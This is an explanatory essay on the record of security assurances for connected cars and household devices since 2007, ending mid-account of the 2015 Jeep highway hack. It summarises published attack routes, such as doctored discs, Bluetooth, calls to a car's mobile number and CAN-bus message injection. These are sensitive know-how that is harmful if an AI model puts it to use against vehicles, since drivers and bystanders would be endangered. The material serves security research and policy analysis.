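# Promises that connected cars and devices could be made secure: the record since 2007 and what it implies for AI agents

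## How cars and household devices became reachable from a distance, and what people feared

A connected car exchanges data with outside computers, usually over the mobile phone network. Connected household devices such as cameras, thermostats and door locks do the same over a home internet line. As both spread, people feared that a stranger might break in from a distance and steal the product, take control of it or hurt somebody with it. Deployment advocates (the companies, trade bodies and commentators who argued for putting these products into use) responded with assurances, meaning public statements that good engineering prevents such attacks, keeps the risk small or will solve the problem in time. Many of these assurances stopped well short of promising perfect security. Developers of AI agents (AI models that take actions through tools such as a browser or an email account) now give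 similar assurances, which is one reason to examine how the earlier ones held up.

### From a phone to a door lock

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called control units, each controlling a part such as the engine, the brakes or the locks. In their 2011 paper *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues cited an estimate that a luxury car has up to 70 control units, with tens of millions of lines of code. Following a single command is the easiest way to see how the outside world reaches these computers.

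Suppose an owner at an airport taps "unlock" in the carmaker's phone app. In a typical design, the app sends the request over the internet to a back-end server, a company computer that stores data about customers' cars and sends commands to them. The server checks that the owner's account is linked to the car, then sends the command over the mobile network to the telematics unit, the part of the car that connects it to the maker. The telematics unit puts a message on the car's internal network. In most cars this is a CAN (Controller Area Network) bus, a shared line over which the car's control units exchange messages. The control unit for the doors reads the message and unlocks them.

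The entertainment system plays no part in this sequence, but it is usually on the same network. *Exploring Controller Area Networks* (Foster and Koscher, 2015) describes a car whose radio received speed readings to adjust its volume. The radio also produced the clicking sound of the turn signal, because the old mechanical relay was gone, and played phone calls from the telematics unit. Cars often have several CAN buses, with gateways that pass selected messages between them, so messages from the music player may be filtered before they can reach the brakes, but the two are still connected.

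Household devices follow the same design with fewer parts. *Securing Embedded Systems* (Koscher, 2014) describes computers inside everyday products "from cars to microwave ovens", increasingly linked to one another and to the internet. Such products are commonly called the "Internet of Things", a term that strictly speaking includes cars, though most people use it for cheaper goods such as cameras, baby monitors, toys, smart locks and some medical devices. A command to a smart lock goes from the app to the seller's server, then through the home router to the lock. Such a device has one main processor rather than a car's 70 control units, and an attacker who controls that processor usually controls everything the device does.

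Connection also changed how makers repair their products. With an over-the-air update, the maker changes the software in a car or device by radio, without a visit to a workshop. Such an update can fix a security flaw in a million cars in days. But an outsider could also use the update channel to install software, so the maker has to secure it.

### Why older in-car networks trusted every message

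The German supplier Bosch began work on the CAN standard in 1983 and presented it to engineers in 1986. Emissions limits had already led carmakers to control engines by computer, and they were finding that control units worked better when they exchanged information. Foster and Koscher give two early examples. A transmission can signal the engine to reduce torque during a gear change, which makes the shift smoother and reduces wear on the clutch. An airbag controller can have the fuel pump shut off after a crash. A single shared line for these messages was lighter and cheaper than a separate wire between every pair of units.

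The designers wanted messages to arrive quickly and intact inside an electrically noisy machine. A classic CAN message therefore carries at most eight bytes of data, urgent messages go first, and each message ends with a checksum, a number the receiver uses to detect damage from interference. Every unit on the bus can read every message and send any message, and the other units cannot verify where a message came from. For example, a door controller will unlock the door when it receives a well-formed "unlock" message, whichever unit sent it.

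That was a reasonable choice for a car in 1986. Adding messages to the bus required a connection to the wiring, and a person with that access could do plenty of harm with ordinary tools. Critics made this point about the first car-hacking research, and Checkoway and colleagues conceded that it was fair, because an attacker with physical access could cut the brake lines.

The trust became dangerous when carmakers connected radios to the same network. US rules added another way in by requiring a diagnostic port in cars from 1996. Since 2008, every new car sold in the US has also had to offer diagnostics over CAN, so the port typically connects to at least one major bus. Insurers and others then sold small devices that plug into this port and have their own mobile connection.

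Security engineers call the sum of the points at which an attacker could try to enter a system its attack surface. Checkoway and colleagues sorted a car's attack surface by how close the attacker must come:

- *Indirect physical access.* The attacker never touches the car, and something else carries the harmful data in: a mechanic's diagnostic computer, say, or a disc in the CD player.
- *Short-range wireless.* Bluetooth, keyless entry and tyre-pressure sensors accept signals from somewhere between 5 and 300 metres away, depending on the channel.
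- *Long-range wireless.* This covers broadcasts such as satellite radio and, more importantly, the telematics unit. The mobile network lets an attacker work from any distance, pick out an individual car and get data back from it.

An entry point is useful to an attacker only if it leads to a vulnerability, a flaw that he could use. Researchers have found many vulnerabilities in cars and devices, but the existence of a vulnerability does not mean that anyone has used it to do harm.

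The textbook remedy is to isolate safety-critical functions from anything that communicates with the outside world. Carmakers had trouble doing this fully because many of the features they sold required a connection between the two. A car that calls for help after a crash needs a route from its crash sensors to its telematics unit, and one that police can slow down remotely needs a route from the telematics unit to the engine.

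### OnStar's remote slowdown

General Motors built that second kind of car. Its subsidiary OnStar had offered to locate stolen vehicles by satellite since 1996. In October 2007, *GM and OnStar Create Technology to Help Save Lives* (2007) announced Stolen Vehicle Slowdown, a service meant to end police chases by letting OnStar reduce a moving car's engine power remotely. General Motors cited government figures of about 30,000 chases a year in the United States and roughly 300 deaths from them. It planned to put the function on nearly 1.7 million cars of the 2009 model year.

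The procedure included several human checks. The owner reported the theft to the police and then called OnStar, which confirmed that the owner had not opted out and located the car. Officers could request the slowdown only once they had the car in clear view. The announcement also said there would be safeguards "to ensure that the correct vehicle is slowed down", but it did not describe them or explain what would stop an outsider from sending the same signal.

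When sales began in October 2008, the function was on more than a million cars. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *OnStar Announces Stolen Vehicle Slowdown Technology*, the signal gradually brought the engine down to idle while the brakes and power steering kept working. A year later, a man with a shotgun took a Chevrolet Tahoe from its owner in Visalia, California. OnStar found the car, blocked the ignition so that the thief could not restart it if he stopped, and slowed it down once officers had it in sight. General Motors reported that police recovered the car within 16 minutes of the first call to OnStar and that nobody was hurt. This was the service's first use in a carjacking and one of 38 uses since launch.

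Lauren Weinstein, who ran the PRIVACY Forum mailing list, had raised the objection at once. On 9 October 2007 he told subscribers, in *Stalling Cars Via OnStar* (Weinstein, 2007), that the slowdown function would be "an irresistible challenge to the hacker community", and perhaps to criminal organisations too. He asked them whether they would bet their lives that nobody could hack OnStar. He also doubted that the owner's permission would count for much, since a company able to stop a car would have to do so if a court ordered it. That week, a commenter on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *OnStar to Stop Cars Remotely* (2007) asked what would happen if a hacker ignored or changed the opt-out setting.

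Weinstein had no vulnerability to point to, and his message is not evidence that OnStar was insecure. He was arguing about incentives, and the company's own numbers give his argument some support. Police used the slowdown 38 times in its first year, while more than a million equipped cars were constantly exposed to whatever risk it carried. GM did limit the damage that a misused slowdown could do, since a car idling with working brakes is far less dangerous than one without brakes. But those limits apply only to someone who uses the function as designed. An intruder who took over the telematics unit itself might be able to send other messages to control units that had no way to check them.

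### Three fears that ran together

Weinstein's short message mixed the dangers posed by the police, the clever hacker and the "creepy guy following you on a lonely country road", and later public debate did the same on a larger scale. Three of the fears should be considered separately because they involve different attackers and call for different defences.

The most ordinary fear is break-in and theft. Attackers open, start or track a car, or copy personal data from it, to make money or spy on someone. General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, had part of this in mind at an industry conference in July 2016, when she spoke of customers who bank and pay for things through their cars. She also called cybersecurity "an issue of public safety", as Szczesny (2016) reported in *Connected, self-drive cars pose serious new security challenges*.

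Remote hijacking means taking control of a vehicle's functions from a distance without permission. It endangers the people in and around that one car. Most of the public knew of it only from films until 2015, when two researchers took control of a Jeep on a highway over the internet.

The last fear is of mass harm, either through weaponization, the use of a vehicle or device to cause deliberate physical harm, or through a fleet-wide attack, a single attack that affects many vehicles or devices at once. A San Francisco Chronicle article of October 2016, which the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog republished as *How Self-Driving Cars Could Become Weapons Of Terror*, described a scenario in which hackers paid by a hostile state order large numbers of cars to accelerate and swerve at the same moment. Mary Cummings of Duke University told the newspaper that central control would be the worst arrangement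 because it creates a single point of failure. She was talking about traffic management systems, but a back-end server that can send commands to every car a company has sold raises much the same concern.

Official warnings about weaponized cars began with an FBI report on self-driving cars, which the Guardian obtained through a public records request in 2014. The Guardian's story, which also ran in The Irish Times as *FBI warns driverless cars could be ‘lethal weapons’*, quoted the bureau's view that autonomy would make a car "more of a potential lethal weapon". The report's concrete example was a modest one, that criminals in a self-driving getaway car would have both hands free. The reporter added the idea of cars full of explosives driving themselves to a target, introducing it with "presumably". Patrick Lin pointed out in *Don’t fear the robot car bomb* that the two-page report did not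 mention car bombs directly. Within days, though, Government Technology's *FBI Says Autonomous Vehicles Could Be Lethal Weapons* (2014) said the FBI had warned of driverless cars being "hacked and used" as weapons. The benefits the FBI listed, including fewer crashes involving emergency crews, got less attention.

The technology blog Techdirt objected in *FBI Thinks Driverless Cars Could Be Criminals' New Best Friends* (2014) that a driverless car seemed "an incredibly expensive way to deliver a payload", since a cheaper car with a person at the wheel could carry the same explosives and break the same traffic laws. That reply leaves out the risk to the driver. Lin thought that criminals and terrorists might use car bombs more often if the method no longer killed the driver.

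Alex Rubalcava, a Californian investment adviser, built his warning of August 2015 on the same point. Cole, in *Terrorists Could Make Autonomous Cars A Security Nightmare*, quotes him as saying that autonomous cars would multiply the power of criminals and terrorists more than any other development in decades. In his scenario, an imitator of Timothy McVeigh, who drove a truck bomb to a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, could hire a driverless car under a false identity and never go near the target. This would involve no hacking, because the car would be doing what its paying customer asked. The warning took up a few paragraphs of a long and otherwise bullish market analysis, and part of Rubalcava's concern was that governments would step in and investors would suffer.

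John Carlin, then the US assistant attorney general for national security, spoke at the same 2016 conference as Barra, eight days after a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 84 people. Carlin said the consequences could be "so much greater" with autonomous cars. He expected terrorists to think of driving one into a crowd, but said, "They don't have the capability yet." He did not specify whether they would hijack the car, steal it or hire it.

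Better software can keep hijackers out of a driverless car, but it can't stop a customer from using the car to deliver a bomb. James Niles of Orbit City Lab made this point at a federal hearing in April 2016, saying that a vehicle could have "the highest cybersecurity" and still deliver whatever someone had loaded into it. One proposal at the hearing was to fit driverless cars with sensors that detect hazardous materials and disable the car.

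The question is therefore whether engineering prevented the thefts, the hijackings, the mass attacks, or only some of these harms. The absence of a harm doesn't prove that engineering prevented it, because attackers may have had a way in but no reason to use it. Isaac Porche of the Rand Corporation, a policy research institute, told the Chronicle that a state would think very carefully before doing something that others could read as an act of war. That restraint also protects drivers, but it isn't the result of carmakers' engineering.

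## What the advocates said: public statements and answers to official questions

Carmakers gave most of their early assurances in reply to questions, usually from reporters who had footage of a hacked car or politicians who had a list of questions. These replies, and later ones from self-driving companies, rest on six arguments. Each argument implies a prediction about what attackers would be able to do, so later events could contradict it.

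### Controls isolated from the radio

In December 2013 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to 20 carmakers to ask how they kept intruders out of their cars' networks and protected the data those cars collected. The Auto Alliance, a trade body whose members included General Motors, Ford and Toyota, responded the next day. According to Claims Journal, the Alliance said that "auto control systems are isolated from communications-based functions like navigation and satellite radio".

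Security engineers recommend keeping a car's safety-critical systems on a separate internal network as far as possible. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 32 carmakers, suppliers and experts for *Vehicle Cybersecurity* (2016), and 22 of them gave carmakers this advice. If the gateway to that network passes only messages on an approved list, it will block a brake command that an intruder sends from the music player. One German carmaker told GAO that it had used this design since the late 1990s, at first to keep the system stable rather than to stop hackers.

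Some of the same interviewees warned that complete separation is often impractical. "Isolated" therefore tended to mean "filtered", and a filter is software that can itself have flaws.

Taken literally, the Alliance's sentence means that nobody who breaks in through a car's radio, navigation screen or telematics unit will be able to work its brakes, steering or engine. The Alliance made no exceptions, so a single car could prove it wrong, and one already had. In 2011, Checkoway and colleagues published a remote attack of this kind, though they did not name the carmaker at the time.

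### An attack with a cable does not count

Ford and Toyota had used a different argument that summer, after the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek overrode a driver's commands in a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius using a laptop wired to the diagnostic port. A Toyota spokesman told the BBC that the company did not consider this "hacking", because someone had to connect a device inside the car, where it "would be apparent". Ford called it a "highly aggressive direct physical manipulation of one vehicle" that "would not be a risk to customers on any mass level". Both replies appear in Security Magazine's *Car Hackers Use Laptop to Control Standard Car* (2013).

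Ford's last four words limit the claim to attacks on many cars. They are missing from the version that Ford gave to NBC's *Today* programme, as Jean Taggart quoted it a few days later in Malwarebytes' *More on Subverting Automotive Computing Systems* (2013). In that version the attack "would not be a risk to customers". Either Ford or somebody quoting it had left out the limit, which made the assurance much broader.

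The companies had a reasonable point that needing a cable limits the harm, since an attacker has to get into each car in turn. GAO reached the same conclusion. But Taggart objected that the 2011 research had already shown how to break in remotely. Miller and Valasek had deliberately left remote entry out so that they could study what an intruder could do once inside. Ornes's *How to hack a self-driving car* (2020) recounts that the 2011 researchers had faced the cable objection after their first experiments in 2010, and then demonstrated the remote attack. Toyota answered Miller and Valasek that it was concerned only about wireless attacks and that "our systems are robust and secure".

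This argument implies that nobody will do over the air what the two researchers did with a cable. Ford's fuller statement also implies that no such attack will reach large numbers of cars, which could be true even if someone did attack a car over the air.

### Security from the first stages of design

In its reply to Markey, the Auto Alliance also said that engineers were building in security "from the first stages of design and production" and that "their security testing never stops".

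A year later Michael Cammisa, safety director of the Association of Global Automakers, a second trade body, was more candid about the change. He said in Claims Journal's *Automakers Focus on Driving Away Car Computer Hackers* that designers used to ask how a component might fail, and now they also had to ask "how would somebody maliciously attack the vehicle". If that second question was new in 2014, the designers of cars already on the road had not asked it.

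A promise about method is hard to refute, since a company can test every day and still sell a car with a serious vulnerability. Markey's questions were one way to check it. Sixteen of the 20 carmakers answered, and in February 2015 his staff published a 12-page summary, *Tracking & Hacking*. *Automakers fail to fully protect against hacking* (2015) reported the staff's conclusion that carmakers were filling cars with wireless technology without adequately protecting it against hackers. Practices varied by company, and most companies were not ready to stop an attacker trying to take control of a car over a wireless link.

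The survey was limited because Markey's office tested no cars and relied only on the companies' letters. A company may write a vague letter because its security is poor or because its lawyers are cautious. Still, a company that tested its security continuously should have found these questions easy to answer.

GAO interviewed 8 carmakers, 8 parts suppliers, 3 firms that sell car security products and 13 other experts, 7 of them leading researchers in the field. It conducted some of the interviews on visits to Detroit, Silicon Valley, Brussels and Germany in 2015. GAO chose the participants deliberately, so their answers can't be generalized to the whole industry. The counts below show how many participants raised or supported a point, and those who did not may have talked about something else.

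| Point | Number of the 32 |
|---|---|
| Real attacks that affect safety could come in the near future | 26 |
| The diagnostic port is a concern | 24 |
| Remote attacks are the greatest danger to passengers | 23 |
| Carmakers should be able to send over-the-air updates | 23 |
| Carmakers and suppliers share too little information about security | 15 |
| Protection costs too much | 13 |
| The industry lacks security expertise | 13 |
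| Cars take too long to develop | 12 |
| Attacks like the researchers' would be complex to carry out | 8 |

The interviewees' explanations show why carmakers with good intentions in 2013 still could not have made that year's cars secure. Designers start work about five years before a car goes into production, so a 2015 model carried protections based on what its makers knew in 2010. Most of the better protections can't be added to an existing car. Carmakers often couldn't read the software they bought because suppliers treated it as a trade secret. One researcher told GAO that the vulnerabilities he found lay where code from different companies met. Interviewees also said that the industry had no accepted measure of security, which made it difficult to prove that a car with up to 100 million lines of code was secure.

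Cost was another obstacle. A supplier told GAO that a chip costs between 50 cents and 5 dollars, depending on the protections added to it. Even this small share of a car's price matters because profit margins are narrow, and buyers who will pay for a better screen may not pay for a safer chip.

If the promise held, cars that went on sale from about 2018 should be clearly harder to break into than earlier ones. Given the five-year delay, they were the first whose designers could have followed the Alliance's 2013 description from the start.

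### Cars that stay mostly offline

Self-driving car companies could design the whole vehicle with attackers in mind, and some questioned whether it needed a permanent connection. In January 2017 John Krafcik, chief executive of Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, told the Financial Times that its cars exchanged data with outside computers only when necessary, which left hackers no "continuous line" to attack (as reposted by The Lowdown Blog, 2017).

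Some coverage went further than Krafcik, who did not say that the cars were unhackable or permanently offline. The Drum's headline, *Google takes self-driving cars offline to prevent hacking*, suggests a car with no connection, while *Waymo Touts Its Hack-Resistant Autonomous Driving System* describes one that goes online briefly for information such as traffic updates. An attacker has less time to probe a car that connects for only a few seconds, but that may be enough if he already controls the server it connects to.

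On an undated web page about its security, Waymo makes a slightly different claim. It says its cars "do not rely on a constant connection to operate safely" and that their steering and braking are "designed to be isolated from outside communication". The cars could still be connected all day. Waymo also mentions backup mobile links, encrypted messages and an operations centre that the car can consult about road conditions while remaining responsible for the driving.

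Brad Templeton, a software developer who writes about self-driving cars, worked the idea out in much more detail in *The "disconnected car" is the right security plan for robocars* (2017). A passenger's request to change destination would travel like this:

1. The passenger's phone contacts one of the company's customer servers. It never contacts the driving computer, because Templeton assumes that an attacker already controls the phone.
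2. The customer server reduces the request to a standard command and passes it to a separate headquarters server, the only outside computer with which the car communicates.
3. The headquarters server adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and sends the command over the mobile network. The car throws away anything without a valid signature. It also checks signed commands carefully, in case somebody has broken into headquarters.
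4. The driving computer changes the route and reports its progress to the passenger's screen over a one-way link, so that a hacked entertainment system can't send anything back.

Warnings about traffic and hazards would take a similar route. Cars would never accept messages directly from other cars or traffic lights, although many promoters of "connected cars" wanted them to. Each car would report to its own company's server, and an independent server would collect the reports, check them and pass them on. Templeton thought a message could make the whole trip in less than a tenth of a second, fast enough for almost everything except cars driving in a tight convoy.

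Templeton was most worried about software updates, because a malicious one could take over every car at once. Several auditors, preferably in countries with different governments, would have to sign each update. Cars would normally drive to an update station to collect it, so that an unexpected mass update would send cars onto the streets where people could see them. Urgent fixes could go over the air, with more signatures. Each car would have a different master key, kept in a vault that several executives would have to open together. He wanted a system that even the company's chief executive could not subvert, because the attacker he had in mind was a foreign intelligence agency with spies on the software team.

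Templeton acknowledged that the set of messages between headquarters and the cars would still be complicated, and he called it the greatest risk if an attacker got hold of the headquarters server or its keys. He also acknowledged that strict security tends to lock out the rightful user, so a mistake with the keys could leave cars unable to move. In the comments, Shai Machnes argued that Templeton was going too far. Machnes agreed that cars should not take messages directly from each other, but thought that separate networks, firewalls and signed software would give very good security with less inconvenience. Templeton replied that he had asked what benefit each connection brought and had cut those that brought little.

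If limited connection works as Krafcik and Templeton expected, attackers should not be able to take over the driving of such cars through the mobile link, a phone or a nearby vehicle. Any who do take over should have got in through the company's own servers or keys. The security of the back-end servers is therefore a better test of this assurance than the security of the car.

### A fleet-wide attack made "basically impossible"

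Tesla's cars connected far more than Waymo's did. On 15 July 2017 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, spoke to a meeting of state governors in Providence, Rhode Island, where Doug Burgum of North Dakota asked him how Tesla guarded against hackers. Musk replied that a fleet-wide attack was one of the biggest concerns for self-driving vehicles. He said somebody could order every self-driving Tesla in the country to drive to Rhode Island as a prank, and that would be the end of Tesla.

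In the transcript published by Electrek, Musk said that Tesla had to "make super sure" that a fleet-wide hack was "basically impossible". In Highways Magazine's *Musk fears a fleet-wide hack of driverless vehicles* (2017), he went further, saying Tesla was ensuring that attacks on particular vehicles, as well as on the whole fleet, "can't occur". Brown's headline, *Elon Musk Just Revealed Why a Mass Tesla Hack is 'Impossible'*, presented the goal of preventing a fleet-wide hack as already achieved. Musk was more careful at the end of his answer, saying that he didn't want to "tempt fate" and that Tesla was good at software compared with other carmakers.

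He said passengers would have a button that "no amount of software can override", which would return control to them and cut the car's link to Tesla's servers. He also said the car's subsystems had their own encryption, so even intruders who got into the car "cannot take control of the powertrain or braking system".

The button is a good idea because it would work however the attacker got in, including through a flaw that nobody had found yet. But it needs a passenger to press it, and the self-driving cars sent to Rhode Island might be empty. WonderHowTo's *Today's Top News* also pointed out that Musk had not explained how the button would work. The claim about brakes was in the present tense, so others could test it at once. The year before, after Chinese researchers broke into a Model S remotely, Tesla had begun to require a digital signature on new software for the car's internal computers.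 Its technology chief, JB Straubel, said this was something "we've wanted to do for a while", which implies that Tesla had sold cars without it.

Musk therefore made a cautious prediction, that nobody will take over the Tesla fleet, and a bold one, that nobody who breaks into a single Tesla will reach its motor or brakes. The second could fail even if the first held. A fleet-wide attack could also do damage without disabling the brakes. Skanda Vivek, a physicist at Georgia Gwinnett College, and his colleagues simulated rush-hour traffic in which hackers stopped some of the cars. Ornes reports that stopping 10 to 20 percent of the cars in the simulation brought half of Manhattan to a standstill, including ambulances.

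Tesla was less confident when it addressed investors. In its annual filing for 2018, it wrote that "there can be no assurance that vulnerabilities will not be exploited" before Tesla could find them. Consumer Watchdog's *Kill Switch*, published in July 2019, collected this and similar passages. General Motors told investors that hackers had reportedly tried to get into its vehicles' systems and might try again. Ford warned that an attack could affect the safety of its cars.

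Consumer Watchdog argued that companies were admitting to shareholders what they hid from drivers. The filings support this only in part. Lawyers write the risk warnings in them to protect the company if something goes wrong, and include remote possibilities as well as likely ones. The two most striking quotations, in which BMW and Daimler rated their risk as "high", concern company-wide information technology, not the hacking of cars. The filings do show that by 2019 Tesla, Ford and General Motors would not promise investors that their defences would hold.

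The rest of *Kill Switch* came from five months of work with industry engineers who stayed anonymous for fear of losing their jobs. They objected mainly to connecting the entertainment unit both to the internet and to the networks that carry commands to the engine and brakes. They conceded that a gateway between the unit and those networks makes an attack harder, but said it also adds more software that could have flaws. Consumer Watchdog estimated that a fleet-wide attack at rush hour could kill about 3,000 people. It demanded a 50-cent switch in every car to physically disconnect it from the internet, much like what Musk had promised passengers two years earlier.

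### Fears that outran the danger

The last argument is more about motives than engineering. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who was not in the car business, took the fear of robot car bombs seriously when he wrote about it in August 2014. He noted that vehicle bombs had killed or injured about 4,000 people worldwide in the first half of that year, and that machines usually take over work that is dangerous for people. But some bombers seek martyrdom and see death as part of the reward, and Lin thought they "probably wouldn't be tempted much by self-driving technology".

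A reader replied that few militants are suicide bombers. Groups spend a lot to train them and often promise to support their families for life, so a group might gladly use a machine instead, though the reader expected small drones to be more attractive than cars. Some evidence supports this view. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) cites the Finnish security firm F-Secure, which reported "concrete evidence" that the Islamic State group was considering self-driving cars in place of suicide bombers. Lin's argument implies that bombers will go on using ordinary vehicles even where they could get driverless ones. F-Secure's claim weakens his reasoning about motives, but it doesn't show that the group had such a car.

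Stuart McClure, chief executive of the security firm Cylance, made a similar case about hacking in 2013. He told Claims Journal that cars were vulnerable, but that the average driver ran little risk because attacks on cars were far more cumbersome than attacks on PCs. He predicted that criminals would steal personal data from carmakers' corporate servers, which held the records of millions of customers, before they bothered to attack a car's brakes. This was among the most specific predictions that anyone made.

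All six arguments rest on a comparison with ordinary accidents. According to GAO, crashes killed 32,675 people in the United States in 2014, down from 42,836 ten years earlier, partly because of safety features such as airbags. The federal road safety regulator attributed 94 percent of crashes to human error, so automatic braking and similar technology could save many lives. Consumer Watchdog estimated that a fleet-wide attack would kill 3,000 people, about as many as ordinary crashes kill in five weeks. Technology that prevented one in ten crash deaths would save more people each year than one such attack would kill.

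That is a strong reason to automate cars but a weaker one to connect them, because a car that brakes for a pedestrian uses its own sensors and needs no mobile network. Connection does save some lives by letting a car call for help and its maker repair faults quickly, but the 94 percent figure doesn't measure how many.

### What the sceptics predicted, and what nobody could see

Few of the sceptics thought that security work was useless. Beau Woods of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote that self-driving cars and the systems around them were so complex that they would fail in unpredictable ways, and that "complexity is the enemy of security". He recommended fewer entry points, isolation of safety-critical parts and secure updates, which is close to what the carmakers said they were doing. He disagreed with them about how well these measures would work in such complex systems.

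In 2019 Charlie Miller, who had by then joined the self-driving company Cruise, wrote that "it is impossible to make something perfectly secure and unhackable". Most of the carmakers' statements are compatible with that. The Auto Alliance's sentence on isolation and Musk's on brakes are harder to reconcile with it, since neither allowed for any failure. Miller's view is difficult to test, because it would remain true even if only one car were hacked in a century.

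Other sceptics made predictions that were easier to prove wrong. Vivek said, "If it can be hacked, it will be hacked," and Consumer Watchdog reported experts' view that without better security an attack meant to cause damage was inevitable. The 26 GAO interviewees worried about real attacks in the near future. If they were all right, such attacks should by now appear in the incident record. When GAO published its report in March 2016, nobody had reported a remote attack outside research that affected safety.

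None of these statements shows what engineers and executives believed in private. Press officers wrote some of them, lawyers wrote others, and Musk was answering a question on a stage. The second-hand accounts conflict: some of GAO's interviewees thought that certain carmakers had until recently been reluctant to accept hacking as a real threat, while Consumer Watchdog's anonymous engineers said that executives knew the danger and went ahead for profit. Both accounts could be true of different companies, but it would take internal emails and test reports to find out which account fits which company.

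## Attack demonstrations on whole cars, 2010 to 2016

Between 2010 and 2016, three groups of researchers hacked whole cars and published what they could make the cars do. Carmakers usually replied that the latest attack was unrealistic because it required some condition, such as a laptop inside the car, and the next experiment usually removed that condition.

### Inside the network, 2010

In May 2010 Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, published *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*. To find out what somebody already connected to a car's internal network could do, they plugged into a sedan's diagnostic port and sent their own messages. They could show a false speed on the dashboard, shut off the engine, and apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did. They did not name the car, but Valasek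 and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, say it was probably a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu.

The sedan had more than one CAN bus, and the team assumed that the maker had separated them for security. They still crossed from one to another by altering a control unit connected to both. The following year, Checkoway and colleagues reported that industry experts had since told the team that carmakers often divided the network for bandwidth and integration. The presence of a second bus is therefore weak evidence that the carmaker meant it as a security barrier.

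### Getting in without touching the car, 2011

Critics replied that the attacker had needed to be in the car. Checkoway's team, from the same two universities, set out to test that objection. It used a moderately priced sedan with fewer than 30 control units. The maker had built between 100,000 and 200,000 of these cars that year. The researchers worked on two of them so that a quirk of one car could not explain the results. They studied the software in the parts that receive outside data, and tried at least one route in each class of access: indirect physical, short-range wireless and long-range wireless.

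Every route the researchers demonstrated gave them complete control of the car's systems. The table shows their rough ratings of how many cars each route could reach and how much work it took to develop.

| Route | Would the driver or mechanic notice? | Scale | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc with a false update for the media player | Yes | Small | Medium |
| Disc with a doctored song | Yes, as a faulty disc | Medium | Medium to high |
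| Garage's diagnostic device, reached over its Wi-Fi | No | Small | Low |
| Malicious software spreading between diagnostic devices | No | "Viral" | Low |
| Malicious app on a phone already paired with the car | No | Large | Low to medium |
| Bluetooth, from close by | No | Small | Low to medium |
| Call to the car's own mobile number | No | Large | Medium to high |

The phone call was the strongest evidence against the critics because it worked over any distance. To show what an attacker could do afterwards, the team took over two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and had both respond to a single command, which for safety only made their audio systems chime. None of the other experiments came closer to a fleet-wide attack. The demonstration is directly relevant to Ford's later assurance that an attack through a cable posed no risk "on any mass level", because it didn't need a cable.

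The researchers also staged a theft. They unlocked a car remotely, started it and got past its immobiliser. An accomplice then drove it only forward and backward, because they did not want to break the steering lock. In another test they recorded conversations in the cabin and sent them out over the internet.

Nearly all the vulnerabilities lay where code from one organisation met code from another. The telematics unit, for example, used a supplier's software to carry data over an ordinary voice call. The flaw was in the code connecting that software to the rest of the unit. The programmers who wrote this connecting code seem to have misunderstood what the supplier's software could pass to it. The researchers found no flaw in the supplier's software itself. The Bluetooth vulnerability had a similar cause.

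Checkoway and colleagues traced this pattern to the closed supplier software that GAO's interviewees later complained about. Each supplier can test its own part thoroughly and still miss a mistaken assumption in someone else's part. The Auto Alliance said that engineers' "security testing never stops", but even if that was true at every supplier, these flaws would still have reached customers.

### A Ford, a Toyota and a laptop, 2013

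Chris Valasek and Charlie Miller took remote entry as proven and returned to what an intruder could do next. With a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency, they bought a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius, both 2010 models with automatic parking. IOActive, the security firm that employed Valasek, published the results as *Adventures in Automotive Networks and Control Units* (2013).

In some circumstances the researchers could control the steering, braking and acceleration of both cars, as well as their displays. Control of the steering was new, because the 2010 sedan didn't have the kind of steering unit that acts on messages from the network, which cars need to park themselves or stay in lane. The Prius also had a collision-prevention system that braked the car when it received certain messages, so an intruder who could send those messages didn't need a flaw in the brakes. On the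 Ford, the researchers had to exploit a vulnerability to interfere with the brakes. Toyota's crash-prevention features therefore made its car easier to misuse, though that doesn't show that they did more harm than good.

The university teams had withheld their code and the name of their car. Valasek and Miller published everything needed to repeat their work, arguing that outsiders could not examine cars without tools. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later used the same tools for its own testing.

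Both carmakers played the research down, and neither promised a fix, according to Dark Reading's *Car Hackers Release Tools*. Toyota said that only wireless attacks concerned it, which provoked the researchers. Valasek and Miller later wrote that they wanted to show a remote attack on an unaltered car because carmakers had made remote security "such a point of pride."

### Ranking cars on paper, 2014

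They needed a car to try it on, and examining one closely takes months. So they collected technical documents from manufacturers' websites and compared 21 vehicles, from model year 2006 to 2015, without attacking any of them. Valasek and Miller (2014), in *A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces*, divided a remote attack on a car's safety into three stages:

1. The attacker takes over a control unit that receives signals from outside, such as the one that handles Bluetooth.
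2. He gets messages from there to the units for the brakes, steering or engine. In many designs the first unit can't reach these directly, and he must trick or take over a gateway.
3. He makes the target unit do something dangerous. The messages differ from maker to maker, and some units refuse certain commands while the car is moving.

The survey roughly estimated the difficulty of each stage from the size of the car's attack surface, the separation of its networks, and the number of features that let a computer move the car. It could not measure vulnerabilities, and Valasek and Miller warned that the car that looked weakest might be very well programmed and the one that looked strongest might be easy to break.

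The 2014 Jeep Cherokee and two other vehicles ranked as the most promising targets. The Jeep had a large attack surface, a simple network and many computer-controlled features, and the researchers could afford one. Their successful attack on it fits the ranking, but they never tried to attack a car ranked as a poor target, so their work doesn't show whether a good score meant a safer car.

### The Jeep on the highway, 2015

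The researchers used an unmodified Jeep from a dealer. They reached its radio over the mobile network and, through it, the control units that move the car. The car had to be switched on, but the driver did not have to do anything. Krisher (2015), in *Automakers trying to prevent hackers from commandeering cars*, reported that the laptop used in the attack was in Pittsburgh and the car was in St Louis.

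The researchers disabled the transmission while a reporter from *Wired* was driving the car on Interstate 64. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (2015), the reporter describes "narrowly averting death by semi-trailer" before rolling down an exit ramp and restarting the car. Running the experiment this way was reckless, but it showed that such an attack could work on a moving car on a public road.

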